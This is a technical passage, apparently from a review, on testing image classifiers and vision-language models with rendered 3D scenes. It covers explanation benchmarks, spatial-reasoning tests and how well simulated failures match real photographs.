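where z_c is the score for the class. If the reference image is black, x_i − b_i is close to zero for a pixel of black coffee, so the pixel gets almost no importance even if the darkness of the coffee decided the answer. A different reference image would give a different map. The liquid test also depends on a comparison, but the tester chooses it openly: coffee instead of milk, or coffee instead of water.

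### Grading explanations with removable parts

A saliency map on a photograph is hard to check because nobody knows which pixels the model used. A common check is to black out the highest-scoring pixels and see whether the model's answer changes. But models rarely train on photographs with parts blacked out, so the black areas themselves may change the answer.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) avoided this problem in *FunnyBirds* by rendering birds with removable parts. Each bird's neutral body can take any of 4 beaks, 6 pairs of wings, 4 pairs of feet, 3 pairs of eyes and 9 tails, which makes 2,592 possible birds. They picked 50 of these at random as species, then rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images with random viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

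When the renderer removes a tail, it draws whatever was behind the tail, so the image has no hole. To train the networks on birds with missing parts, Hesse and colleagues also removed random parts from the birds in half of the training images. If the remaining parts matched several species, the researchers counted all of those species as equally correct. They could then measure a part's importance as the drop in the network's score for the bird's species when they removed that part.

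They graded explanations on three qualities, each with a score from 0 to 1:

- **Completeness** is high if the network gives the same answer when only the parts marked as important remain, and a different answer when those parts are gone. Explanations lose points for marking parts that don't matter.
- **Correctness** is high if the explanation ranks the five parts in the same order as their measured importance.
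- **Contrastivity** is high if an explanation changes properly with the species. A bird may share its beak and tail with one species and its wings and feet with another, and the explanation for each species should highlight the parts it shares.

The formula for correctness is

SD = ½ + (1/2N) Σ ρ_n,

where N is the number of test images and ρ_n is the rank correlation between the two orderings for image n. A method that ranked the parts at random would score about 0.5.

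They tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. This table gives some of the results, with the average of the three qualities in the last column:

| Method | Network | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Chefer LRP | ViT-B/16 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Grad-CAM | VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
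| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Grad-CAM | ViT-B/16 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Integrated Gradients | VGG16 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | ViT-B/16 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| RISE | ViT-B/16 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

BagNet ranked first. This network classifies small patches of the image separately and adds up the results, so a map of the patches' scores is close to a record of its calculation. But that map can't explain a different network, such as ResNet-50. Among the methods that work with all three ordinary networks, Integrated Gradients had the best average score. Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from a late layer, did as well as any other method on VGG16 but much worse on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, so a method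 that scores well on one network may not score well on another.

Small differences in the last column mean little. When Hesse and colleagues trained networks a second time, the average score changed by as much as 0.039, about the size of BagNet's lead. Some low averages are also misleading. LIME averaged 0.3 because it marks regions only as important or not, so it scored zero on the two qualities that need a ranking. Its completeness was between 0.86 and 0.91.

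Correctness was the main weakness. The best score, 0.79 for RISE on ViT-B/16, corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.58. Many methods found the parts that mattered but ranked them poorly. ProtoPNet did worse than a random ranking. It explains an answer by matching patches of the image to patches from training images, but the two patches touched the same part of a bird in only 510 of 1,000 matches. About a quarter of the patches in the test images touched no part of a bird.

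Some of the low correctness may come from the measure, which removes one part at a time and leaves the other four. With only 50 species among 2,592 possible birds, four parts are usually enough to identify the species. If the network could recognise a bird equally well by its beak or its wings, removing either might barely lower the network's score, and both would seem unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes the network handles each part separately. Five parts can be present or absent in only 32 combinations, so a tester could render all of them and average each part's effect over every combination of the others.

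The birds also look like cartoons. The team found that adding real backgrounds and textured parts made little difference to the results, but they still recommend testing explanation methods on photographs too. A method that fails on these simple birds probably shouldn't be trusted much on photographs. A high score is weaker evidence of how a method will perform on photographs, because a street scene doesn't divide into five parts as the birds do.

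### What the layers of a network represent

Controlled scenes can also help describe how a network processes an image before it gives an answer. In *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, Aubry and Russell (2015) measured how strongly properties of a scene affect the numbers inside a network. They studied two versions of AlexNet, one trained to classify objects and the other places, and a network from the VGG family. Their images included matt renderings of 2,896 chairs, cars, sofas, toilets and beds.

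Let F(θ) be the list of numbers that one layer produces for a scene with settings θ, after subtracting the average over all scenes. They split it into

F(θ) = F₁(θ₁) + F₂(θ₂) + … + Δ(θ).

Here F₁(θ₁) is the average of F over all scenes in which the first property has the value θ₁, and the other terms are defined the same way. The remainder Δ is whatever the separate properties don't explain, such as the interaction between zoom and background for the orange. Because the scenes include every combination of settings, the parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of F, so each property accounts for a definite share of that variance.

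A simple test used a black rectangle on a white background, with 36 positions and 12 ratios of width to height. These are the shares for the last three layers of AlexNet before the class scores:

| Layer | Position (%) | Width-to-height ratio (%) | Remainder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool5 | 49.8 | 9.5 | 40.8 |
| fc6 | 45.1 | 22.3 | 32.6 |
| fc7 | 33.9 | 37.0 | 29.1 |

From layer to layer, the rectangle's position accounted for less of the variation and its shape for more. This is desirable in a network that has to name an object wherever it appears. The variation left over after accounting for each property also shrank, which means that the two are easier to separate in the later layers. With the 3D objects, sensitivity to viewpoint also fell over the last layers, and the VGG network was less sensitive to viewpoint in fc7 than the other two networks.

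The places network was more sensitive to colour than the other two, especially to background colour. When Aubry and Russell showed the networks a coloured square on a coloured background, the background's share of the variance in layer fc7 was 3.8 times the square's in the places network and about twice the square's in the other two. All three networks received the same images, and the places network has the same design as AlexNet, so the difference between it and AlexNet is probably due to training.

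A large share of the variance doesn't mean that a property influences the answer. In AlexNet, the difference between the scores of classes c and j is

z_c − z_j = (w_c − w_j) · F + constant,

where F is now the output of fc7, and w_c and w_j are the weights the network has learned for the two classes. A change of viewpoint could move F a long way at right angles to w_c − w_j and leave this difference exactly as it was. A small change in some other direction could reverse the answer.

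Changing the network's internal numbers as well as the scene could connect the two kinds of evidence. In the mug example, a researcher could run the classifier on the image with milk, replace a few numbers in one layer with those from the image with coffee, and check whether the answer becomes "coffee mug". If it does, those numbers carry enough information about the liquid to change the decision.

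### Building scenes that a network treats as the same

Another way to study a network is to look for changes it ignores. Lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same colour to a person, and vision scientists call such physically different but indistinguishable stimuli metamers. Beilharz and Wallis (2025), in *MRD*, searched for scenes that are metamers for a network. They started with the wrong shape or material and changed it until the network's internal response matched its response to a target scene:

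π* = arg min Σ D(g(R(π, v)), g(R(π₀, v))).

R renders the scene from viewpoint v, g is the network's internal response, and D measures the difference between two responses. π₀ is the target's shape or material, and π is the shape or material that the search can change. The camera positions and lighting stay fixed.

In the shape experiments, π started as a sphere with 16,000 corner points, each free to move in three directions. Because there were so many numbers to adjust, the search used Mitsuba, the differentiable renderer in UNDREAM.

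To decide when two responses were similar enough, they ran a second search for each scene that matched the pixels of the target images and ignored the network. They scored how similar the network's response to this search's result was to its response to the target, with 1 as a perfect match. The main search had found a metamer if its own result scored at least as high. By this rule, their tables list metamers in 20 of 24 material experiments but only 15 of 72 shape experiments. Fourteen of those 15 experiments used VGG or LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity built on VGG.

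For a scene of a dragon in a garden, the search with ResNet-50 produced a spiky blob that looks little like a dragon, yet the network's responses to the blob and the dragon had a similarity of 0.972. Beilharz and Wallis suggest that ResNet-50 responds similarly to a very wide range of shapes. If so, a saliency map that highlighted the dragon's outline would make the network's response seem to depend more on the dragon's exact shape than it does.

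The number can't support that conclusion without a comparison. The pixel search reached 0.994 on the same dragon, so the blob isn't a metamer by the paper's own rule. It would also help to know how similar ResNet-50's responses to two unrelated objects are. The paper reports such a comparison only for LPIPS, where a dragon and 1,000 random objects had much lower similarities. For a version of ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, the similarity for a dog reached 0.998 after one pass through the 25 views and never improved, so a score that high may be normal for that network even when the shapes differ.

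The rule is also stricter in some scenes than in others. A dragon under one lighting setup counts as a metamer for VGG with a similarity of only 0.578, because the pixel search did even worse. A monkey's head at 0.995 doesn't count for ResNet-50, because the pixel search reached 0.996. A failed search doesn't prove that a network is sensitive to shape, since the search may have got stuck. Many of the views were also from below, which is rare in ImageNet.

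*Beyond Pixels* (Elumalai, Bashiri and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to study single neurons in V4, an area of the visual cortex that responds to curves, textures and shapes. It used a network that predicts how neurons in a macaque's V4 respond to an image, with no recording from an animal during the search. The method reshaped a mesh, either a sheet or a sphere, to make one neuron's predicted response as strong as possible. Four penalties kept the mesh from tearing, stretching or collapsing.

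The objects resembled the flat images that other methods produce for the same neurons, but the predicted responses to them were weaker. Elumalai and colleagues attribute this to the lack of texture, since their program changed only the shape. Because the objects were 3D, they could then rotate them and move the lamp. For one neuron, the predicted response changed little under moderate rotations but depended strongly on the light, and was highest with the lamp nearly in front and slightly to the upper right. The object's curves were visible under almost every lamp position, so the curves alone can't explain the response.

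The neurons were picked by hand because their preferred images looked like shapes, and the effects of rotation and lighting are shown for only one of them. The network that predicts the neurons' responses is built on a ResNet-50, so some of these preferences could come from the network rather than the monkey. Recording from the same neurons while showing the monkey the rendered objects would show which preferences are the monkey's.

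## What do rendered scenes show about models that combine images and language?

The classifiers in the tests above choose from a fixed list of object names, so they can't answer a question such as whether a mug is to the left of a kettle. A vision-language model takes text as well as images, so a tester can ask it about positions, colours and relations between objects. A renderer suits these tests because the scene file records the position of every object, so a program can write the questions and correct answers without anyone looking at the image.

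Suppose p_a and p_b are the positions of the mug and the kettle, and r is an arrow of length one that points to the camera's right. The mug is to the left of the kettle if

(p_a − p_b) · r < −δ,

where δ is a small margin that leaves out pairs too close to call. On a floor plan with the mug at (1, 4) and the kettle at (3, 2), the difference is (−2, 2). For a camera facing north, r is (1, 0) and the result is −2, so the mug is on the left. If the camera moves round to the east side and faces west, r becomes (0, 1), the result is 2, and the mug is on the right.

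### Choosing a caption or writing an answer

CLIP and similar models choose from a list of captions that the tester supplies, picking the one whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. Random guessing from N captions is right about once in every N images, but a badly chosen list can give the answer away. Bordes and colleagues cite an example from ARO, a test built on photographs. The captions for a picture of a horse eating grass are "the horse eating the grass" and "the grass eating the horse", and a model can reject the second without using the picture.

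Chatbots such as Gemini write their answers instead. The tester then needs a program, or another model, to interpret the text, and has to decide what to do with answers that make no sense. Some answers are also partly right. If the mug is to the left of the kettle and in front of it, and the model answers only "left", a common score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the model's relations that are correct and R is the share of the correct relations that it gave. Here P is 1, R is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Scores of this kind aren't comparable with the share of captions that CLIP gets right.

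### Naming the animals but not placing them

If a model picks the wrong caption for "an elephant on the left and a camel on the right", it may have confused left and right or may not have recognised the camel. To separate these failures, Bordes and colleagues made PUG: SPAR (scene, position, attribute and relation), a set of 43,560 images with questions that get harder one step at a time. Each image shows one of 10 places, either empty or with one or two of 32 animals. Pairs appear on the left and right or at the bottom and top. The animals have either their natural surface or a blue, red, grass or stone texture.

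The first test has 10 captions, one for each place. There are 320 captions when they also name the animal, and 640 when they add its position. With two animals, there are 5,120 captions without positions and 10,240 with them. A final test measures whether the model can tell which animal has which texture.

Bordes and colleagues tested ten models available in 2023, including several versions of CLIP. Most recognised the places. The best model named a single animal and its place correctly in 78% of images, and scores for two animals were much lower. On the salt flats alone, the best score for one animal was 94%, which the researchers take as proof that backgrounds confuse the models. Backgrounds may have this effect, but the comparison exaggerates it, because the models had only 32 captions to choose from instead of 320, and the salt flats were the place where they did best.

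The salt-flat results are more useful for separating recognition from position. If a model recognises the animals but guesses which is where, its score should halve when the captions include positions. These are the 2023 results for the largest OpenCLIP model, an open version of CLIP trained on two billion images:

| Test | Animals only (%) | Half of that (%) | Animals with position or texture (%) |
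|---|---|---|---|
| One animal, left or right | 94.5 | 47.3 | 51.6 |
| One animal, bottom or top | 94.5 | 47.3 | 45.3 |
| Two animals, left and right | 81.0 | 40.5 | 42.1 |
| Two animals, bottom and top | 81.0 | 40.5 | 45.3 |
| Two animals, blue and red | 51.6 | 25.8 | 29.8 |
| Two animals, grass and stone | 47.9 | 23.9 | 27.3 |

The last two columns are close in every row. The model usually identified the animals in the picture, but did little better than chance at locating them or identifying which one was blue.

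A second test gave each of the ten models only two captions, the correct one and a copy with the positions or textures swapped, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 46.7% and 52.0% for one animal on the left or right, and between 53.2% and 56.2% for two animals. On textures, they scored between 49.9% and 57.3%. The best score on any version of the test was 66.9%, for one animal at the bottom or top.

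In the texture images, the blue or grass animal is always on the left, a flaw that might matter for better models. If the correct caption also always names that animal first, a model could learn to pick the caption that starts with "blue" without checking which animal is blue. The low scores suggest that none of these ten models learned to do this.

### Can extra training teach left and right?

Bordes and colleagues next tried to teach CLIP what it was missing by rendering another set, PUG: AR4T, with 249,986 training images and captions such as "banana to the left of chair inside museum". During training, the program sometimes replaced this caption with "chair to the right of banana inside museum", so that CLIP couldn't just link the first word to one side of the picture.

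After this training, CLIP's average score on ARO rose from 57.3% to 65.4%. On PUG: SPAR, its score for one animal on the left or right went from 49.8% to 50.8%, and its score for two animals went from 54.4% to 54.2%. Training on a million images raised the ARO score to 67.5%, but both SPAR scores stayed about the same. Bordes and colleagues conclude that ARO is unreliable, because a model can improve on it without learning the difference between left and right.

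Another possible explanation is that CLIP learned the relations for bananas and chairs but failed to apply them to animals, which look different and stand in different scenes. PUG: AR4T includes 23,216 test images with the same kinds of object as the training images. If the retrained model also fails on those images, it never learned the relations. If it succeeds, it learned them but can't transfer them to animals, and the gain on ARO may be partly real.

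### When images and captions move in different directions

In *PUG*, changing the background shifted the image embeddings of different animals in nearly parallel directions, which may help explain why CLIP struggles. Bordes and colleagues call this kind of predictable change equivariance. They also measured it for captions, and compared the shift in each image's embedding with the shift in its caption's embedding.

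A made-up example with two numbers per embedding shows how this works. Say the penguin's image moves from (1, 4) to (3, 5), which gives the arrow (2, 1), and the cat's image moves from (5, 1) to (7, 2.5), which gives (2, 1.5). Their cosine similarity is

(2 × 2 + 1 × 1.5) / (√5 × √6.25) ≈ 0.98,

so the two images move almost in parallel. If the penguin's caption moves by (−1, 3), its similarity to the arrow of the penguin's image is only 1 / (√5 × √10) ≈ 0.14. The images agree with each other, but the caption goes its own way.

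The averages over nine models in 2023 followed this pattern:

| What changed | Image with image | Caption with caption | Image with its own caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Texture | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Size | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

The caption column is high partly because all the captions follow one template, so the same few words change each time.

The last column bears most directly on the caption tests. Let I_L and I_R be the embeddings of an elephant on the left and on the right, and T_L and T_R those of the two captions, all of length one. To match both images correctly, a model needs I_L · T_L > I_L · T_R and I_R · T_R > I_R · T_L. Adding these and rearranging gives

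(I_L − I_R) · (T_L − T_R) > 0.

The image's arrow and the caption's arrow therefore have to point at least partly the same way. Bordes and colleagues didn't measure this alignment for left and right. For texture, the similarity was barely above zero, which fits the scores near 50%. But even a weak alignment can be enough, because embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. For backgrounds, a similarity of 0.22 accompanied good recognition of places.

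### Picturing the scene from another side

Newer models that write answers do much better on simple questions about position, so testers have moved on to harder ones. *CVT-Bench* (Vellamcheti, Kothapalli and colleagues, 2026) shows models one view of a scene and asks where the objects would be from a different camera position, such as a quarter turn around the table. Its 100 rendered scenes are modeled on CLEVR, an older set of images of plain spheres, cubes and cylinders. Each scene has an average of 57 questions, covering views 45 degrees apart and one from above.

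They tested five models that were current in early 2026. In some runs, they replaced the image with a list of the objects and their bounding boxes. They also checked whether all of a model's answers about a scene could be true of a single arrangement of objects. The answers fail this check if, for example, the model says the mug is to the left of the kettle when viewed from the front and also when viewed from the back.

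| Model | F1 from the image (%) | F1 from the list (%) | Scenes with compatible answers, from the image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.2 | 92.5 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.3 | 86.1 | 63 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 73.3 | 86.1 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.5 OS | 71.8 | 85.2 | 9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.0 | 74.5 | 8 |

Both Qwen models gained more than 12 points from the list, so a large part of their difficulty was reading positions from the image. Kimi gained only 3.5 points, which suggests it struggled with the rotation itself. The models found quarter turns hardest, where left and right become front and behind. Half turns were easier, since they only reverse each direction.

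For comparison, three people answered about 180 questions on three of the rendered scenes and reached an F1 of 84.9%, while the five models averaged 79.9% on the same scenes. Three scenes are too few to show how well people can do, but the questions aren't trivial for them.

Even Gemini did much worse when Vellamcheti and colleagues put 20 scenes with their questions into one prompt. Its F1 from the image fell from 94.2% to 68.2%, and its answers were compatible in only 1% of scenes. In a smaller experiment, they replaced the other 19 scenes with irrelevant text of the same length, and F1 rose from 69.5% to 88.3%, so the length of the prompt explains only a small part of the drop.

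### An impossible shadow or a trace of the edit?

Rendered scenes can test whether a model recognizes when a scene makes physical sense. This matters to people who edit pictures with AI, because an added object may lack a shadow or a mirror reflection. Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026) built such a test in October 2026 with the renderer Mitsuba 3, described in *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* It has 500 scene families, each with one correct image and ten altered ones, for a total of 5,500 images.

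Each altered image breaks one rule. A shadow may be missing or point the wrong way, an object may float, a reflection may show the wrong thing, or a distant object may cover a nearer one. The model has to report whether something is wrong, name the error, draw a box around it and explain it. Because the program introduced the error, it can supply the correct label and box.

A model could also learn to get the label right from traces of the program's editing, without using the shadows. To remove a contact shadow, the dark line where an object touches the floor, the program combines parts of two renderings, which can leave a bright rim that the model could detect.

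Esfahani and colleagues therefore made some errors in two ways. To get a wrong shadow, for example, a program can move the light or paste in a shadow from another rendering. They trained on images made in one way and tested on images made in the other. They used 300 families for training, 50 for choosing the best version of each model, and 50 for each of three tests:

| Test | Right or wrong, F1 (%) | Type of error, F1 (%) | Overlap of boxes (%) |
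|---|---|---|---|
| New scenes, same kinds of object and edit | 94.8 | 64.0 | 60.5 |
| New shapes, materials and lighting | 86.7 | 52.4 | 50.6 |
| New ways of making the errors | 77.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| People, on new scenes of the first kind | 96.0 | 82.0 | 74.0 |

The first three rows are for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model from 2023, after training on the rendered images. The F1 scores are equally weighted averages over the possible answers. Plain accuracy would mislead, because a model that always reports an error would be right 90.9% of the time. Before training, LLaVA did almost exactly that, and accepted only 2% of the correct images.

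Changing how the errors were made lowered the model's score for naming them by 23.2 points, twice the loss from changing the objects and lights. Esfahani and colleagues conclude that the model learned something about physics but also relied heavily on traces of the edits. The score of 40.8% is still far above chance for eleven labels, so some of what the model learned carried over.

The comparison would be stronger if people had also taken the third test. The second way of making an error may produce errors that are harder to see, although Esfahani and colleagues tried to match the size of the affected area and the change. They could also have made harmless edits, such as removing a correct shadow and pasting it back. A model that reports an error in such an image must be reacting to the edit.

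The scenes may also contain a simpler clue. Reflection errors need a reflective back wall, and impossible overlaps need two objects, but each family has only one correct image in the test. A model could learn that a scene with a mirror usually has a reflection error, without using what the mirror shows. This clue would still work when the errors are made in a different way, so part of the 40.8% may come from it.

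In an earlier trial with LLaVA, F1 varied widely by type of error. It was 99% or higher for floating objects and missing contact shadows, 21% for wrong shadow directions, and zero for impossible overlaps, which the model labelled as floating objects. The high score for missing contact shadows is hard to interpret because that error is the most likely to leave a bright rim.

Two newer open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, scored 67.8% and 66.0% for naming errors in the first test. Esfahani and colleagues didn't test any of the large commercial models of 2026, which may rely on other clues or need no special training.

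### Rebuilding the scene

A model can guess correctly that one object is to the left of another, and a question about two objects doesn't test what the model knows about the rest of the scene. In *IR3D-Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could describe every object in a scene. They gave more than 20 models CLEVR images, each containing 3 to 10 objects, along with the exact camera settings. The models had to list each object's position, shape, size, colour and material in a format that Blender could render. Liu and colleagues then matched the rebuilt objects to the originals by their descriptions and compared the two scenes.

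These are some of the results from June 2025. Overlap is the area that the rebuilt object and the original share in the picture, divided by the total area they cover together.

| Model | Correct number of objects | Correct relations | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
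| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

All five models scored above 96 out of 100 for colour, size, material and shape. They identified what was in the picture but put it in the wrong place. Shifting a square sideways by 80% of its width gives an overlap of 0.11 with its original position. The paper's running text gives quite different numbers, such as an overlap of 0.41 for Gemini, so the size of the error is uncertain, but both sets of numbers show that the models are weak at locating objects.

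Liu and colleagues think the models don't see precisely enough, but the scores for relations suggest another problem as well. One object is normally either left or right of another, and either in front of or behind it, so placing objects at random should get about half of the relations right. Most models did worse than that. A model that sees the picture perfectly would also score low if it confused two of Blender's coordinate axes. Asking about the relations in plain words would avoid this problem.

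Models produce better scenes when they compare their rendering with the original and try again. After ten rounds of this, GPT-4o's scenes were about as good as Gemini's first attempts. *Vision-as-Inverse-Graphics Agent via Interleaved Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly writes code, renders the scene and inspects the picture.

The newest results come from a harder task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CineRecon*, gave 12 models 50 short videos from films, games and real life in October 2026 and asked them to rebuild each one as a moving scene in Blender. The models could render their work and correct it as often as they liked. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared the frames with the original and scored them from 0 to 100:

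| Model | Overall | Objects present | Spatial relations | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.6 | 88.3 | 75.5 | 46.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.8 | 81.2 | 62.5 | 28.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.4 | 71.8 | 46.6 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 66.9 | 40.8 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.1 | 32.0 | 11.3 | 4.8 |

The scores aren't comparable with those of IR3D-Bench, but every model was again better at including the right objects than at arranging them. Actions such as grasping something or landing after a jump were harder still. Poor modelling of surfaces and shapes doesn't explain this, because Opus 5.5 scored only 60.8 for movement and actions combined in a version of the task where models could use simple blocks for people and cars. When it couldn't revise its work after rendering, its overall score fell from 76.6 to 66.4.

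Gemini 3.1 Pro came last at rebuilding videos, although it was by far the best of the five models at answering questions about unseen views. Rebuilding a video also takes a lot of programming and many rounds of correction, so a low score doesn't prove that a model misunderstood what it saw.

People who compared pairs of rebuilt scenes ranked the 12 models almost the same way as the automatic judge. But both rankings were based only on the view from the original camera. A small car close to the camera can look like a large one further away, and the true positions in a film clip are unknown. With rendered videos, the tester could compare the rebuilt positions with the true ones.

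## Do failures found in simulation also occur with real objects and cameras?

A classifier that misses a rendered mug might recognise a real mug in the same pose. To find out, a tester can rebuild the rendered scene with real objects, photograph it from the same position and run the model on the photograph. This is called a matched capture. A tester can also start with an existing photograph and make a rendering to match it. Either way, someone has to arrange objects and take photographs by hand, so these tests are much smaller than the searches in simulation that come before them.

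### Eighty scenes in a studio

Leclerc and colleagues tested 3DB's findings in a room they set up as a studio. They made a 3D copy of the room, working out its shape and materials from reference photographs and its lighting from a high-resolution environment map. According to their blog post about 3DB, they used eight real objects with closely matching 3D models, including the mug from their other experiments.

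They rendered each object in realistic poses and positions around the virtual studio and ran ResNet-18 on the images. For each object, they picked five scenes that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong, 80 scenes in total. To rebuild a scene, they put the real object roughly in position and opened an iPhone app they had written for this purpose. The app lays a see-through copy of the rendering, or just its edges, over the live camera picture so that the photographer can shift the object and the phone until the outlines line up. They took every picture with a hand-held iPhone 12 Pro.

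ResNet-18 was right on both images or wrong on both in 85% of the pairs, or 68 out of 80. To see how precise that figure is, one can use Wilson's formula for a confidence interval,

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with p = 0.85, n = 80 and z = 1.96. This gives a 95% interval from 76% to 91%. The true uncertainty is probably a little larger, because ten photographs of the same hammer share any fault in the hammer's mesh and so carry less information than photographs of ten different tools. A modest correlation of 0.1 between pictures of the same object would widen the interval to about 71% to 93%.

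Even the bottom of that range is well above chance. If the simulated results were unrelated to the real ones, the two would still agree in half of the pairs, however hard each object is, because every object contributes five simulated successes and five simulated failures. Agreement rises above 50% only if the renderings show which poses of the same object cause failures; knowing which objects are difficult is not enough.

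Agreement here means only that the classifier was right both times or wrong both times. If it called the rendered hammer a hatchet and the real one a screwdriver, the pair would count as a match. This measure is adequate for finding where the classifier fails, but it gives little support to explanations that depend on which wrong label the classifier gives, such as when it calls a mug a "bucket" because the mug holds water.

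### Metal objects matched less well

Leclerc and colleagues found that simulated and real results matched more reliably for objects with simple, non-metallic materials, such as the bowl, mug and sandal, than for metallic ones, such as the hammer and drill. They suggest that tuning the 3D materials more carefully might raise the agreement, but say that checking this would require a larger study.

With ten photographs per object, the differences are hard to measure. The 95% interval for the match rate is about 60% to 98% for an object with nine matches and 40% to 89% for one with seven. The metal objects also differ from the others in shape. A bowl looks almost the same when turned a few degrees, but the classifier's accuracy on the drill varied widely with orientation, so a small error in placing the drill could prevent a match even if the metal were rendered perfectly.

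ResNet-18 missed the rendered bowl and mug in most of the easy views. It seems likely that this particular bowl and mug are hard for it in real life too, because its results on the real and rendered versions matched well. If bad scans had been the main reason for the misses, ResNet-18 would often have recognised the real bowl in poses where it missed the rendered one.

### What the studio test left out

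The 80 scenes varied only the object's pose, orientation and place in the room. Leclerc and colleagues do not report checking their results on backgrounds, animal skins or liquids against photographs. The liquids would have been the easiest to check, by photographing the same mug from the same position with coffee in it and then with milk.

A test of that kind would also show whether a change has the same effect in photographs as in simulation, which the 85% doesn't measure and only pairs of photographs can establish. If each image matched its photograph with a probability of 0.85, independently of the others, both images of a counterfactual pair would match only 0.85² = 72% of the time. The true share could be higher, because a fault such as a slightly wrong glaze affects both renderings and may cancel out when they are compared.

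Existing photographs give some looser support. In renderings, ResNet-18 seemed to do worse on the mug when the side opposite the handle faced the camera. Leclerc and colleagues looked through ImageNet's validation photographs and report that the classifier struggled with coffee mugs whose handle was hidden, and also with mugs seen from higher up. They give no numbers, and the validation set has only 50 photographs of coffee mugs. But those photographs show many different mugs, so the weakness apparently isn't specific to one mesh.

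### How many real failures would a simulator miss?

An agreement rate mixes two rates that matter to different people. Leclerc and colleagues call them predictive values. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of simulated successes that turn out to be successes in the photographs. The negative predictive value, or NPV, is the share of simulated failures that turn out to be failures. If f is the share of all scenes that fail in simulation, the overall agreement is

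A = (1 − f) × PPV + f × NPV.

Suppose that 90% of simulated successes and 80% of simulated failures also occur in photographs (these numbers are invented). In a sample with equal numbers of both, like the studio sample, simulation and photographs agree in 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 85% of cases.

Outside such a sample, failures are often rarer. If only 10% of scenes fail in simulation, agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 89%, which looks like an improvement. These are the results for 1,000 scenes:

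| | Model is right on the photograph | Model is wrong on the photograph | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is right on the rendering | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Model is wrong on the rendering | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

The model fails on 170 of the real scenes, and the simulator flags only 80 of them, or 47%. The other 90 are among the 900 scenes where the simulator predicted no failure. The simulation also underestimates the failure rate, at 10% instead of 17%. Simulated and real outcomes agree in 89% of the scenes, only 6 percentage points more than the 83% that would be correct if we assumed, without any simulation, that the model was always right.

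This simulator is useful to a developer looking for failures to fix, because four out of five of the failures it finds also occur with real objects and cameras. It would be a poor basis for declaring the model safe, since it misses more than half of the model's real failures.

The studio test doesn't show which of these situations applies to 3DB. Picking five successes and five failures per object works well for estimating the two predictive values, but it leaves out how common failures were among all the rendered scenes. That share is also needed to work out how many real failures the simulation missed. Even then, the estimate would be rough. If four of the 40 photographs of simulated successes had been failures, the 95% interval for that rate would run from 4% to 23%. In the table above, the simulator could then be flagging between 28% and 69% of the real failures. Photographing mostly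 scenes that the model got right in simulation would narrow this range, though most testers would probably rather photograph the ones it got wrong.

Predictive values also depend on the search space. They apply to another mix of scenes only if the simulated successes and failures in that mix closely resemble those in the photographs, so values from a tidy studio may not hold in a crowded kitchen.

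### Starting from failures that people had already photographed

To test whether real failures also occur in simulation, Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 had misclassified, five for each of their 30 objects. As in their earlier checks, they replaced the object in each photograph with a similar rendered one in the same pose. When the photograph looked unlike the usual ImageNet picture, such as one of a vehicle lying on its side, Inception-v3 also misclassified the rendering 98.3% of the time. They take this to confirm that their renderings are realistic and that the failing poses exist in the real world.

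The photographs alone establish the second conclusion. The 98.3% is much weaker evidence that the renderings are accurate. In the random search, Inception-v3 had misclassified a typical object in about 97% of all poses, so it would have misclassified a rendering of almost any odd pose, whether or not it misclassified the real object. Even a broken renderer that drew every object as a featureless black shape would have scored close to 100%.

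Because this test started from known failures, it covers only the column of the table above where the model is wrong on the photograph. Filling the other column would require photographs of overturned buses and tilted jeeps that Inception-v3 classified correctly. If it also classified renderings of those objects correctly, the renderings would be tracking the real objects. If it misclassified them, the simulation would be producing false alarms, which this test could not detect. In the studio, the simulation came first, so the model could have failed in simulation and succeeded on the photograph, or the reverse.

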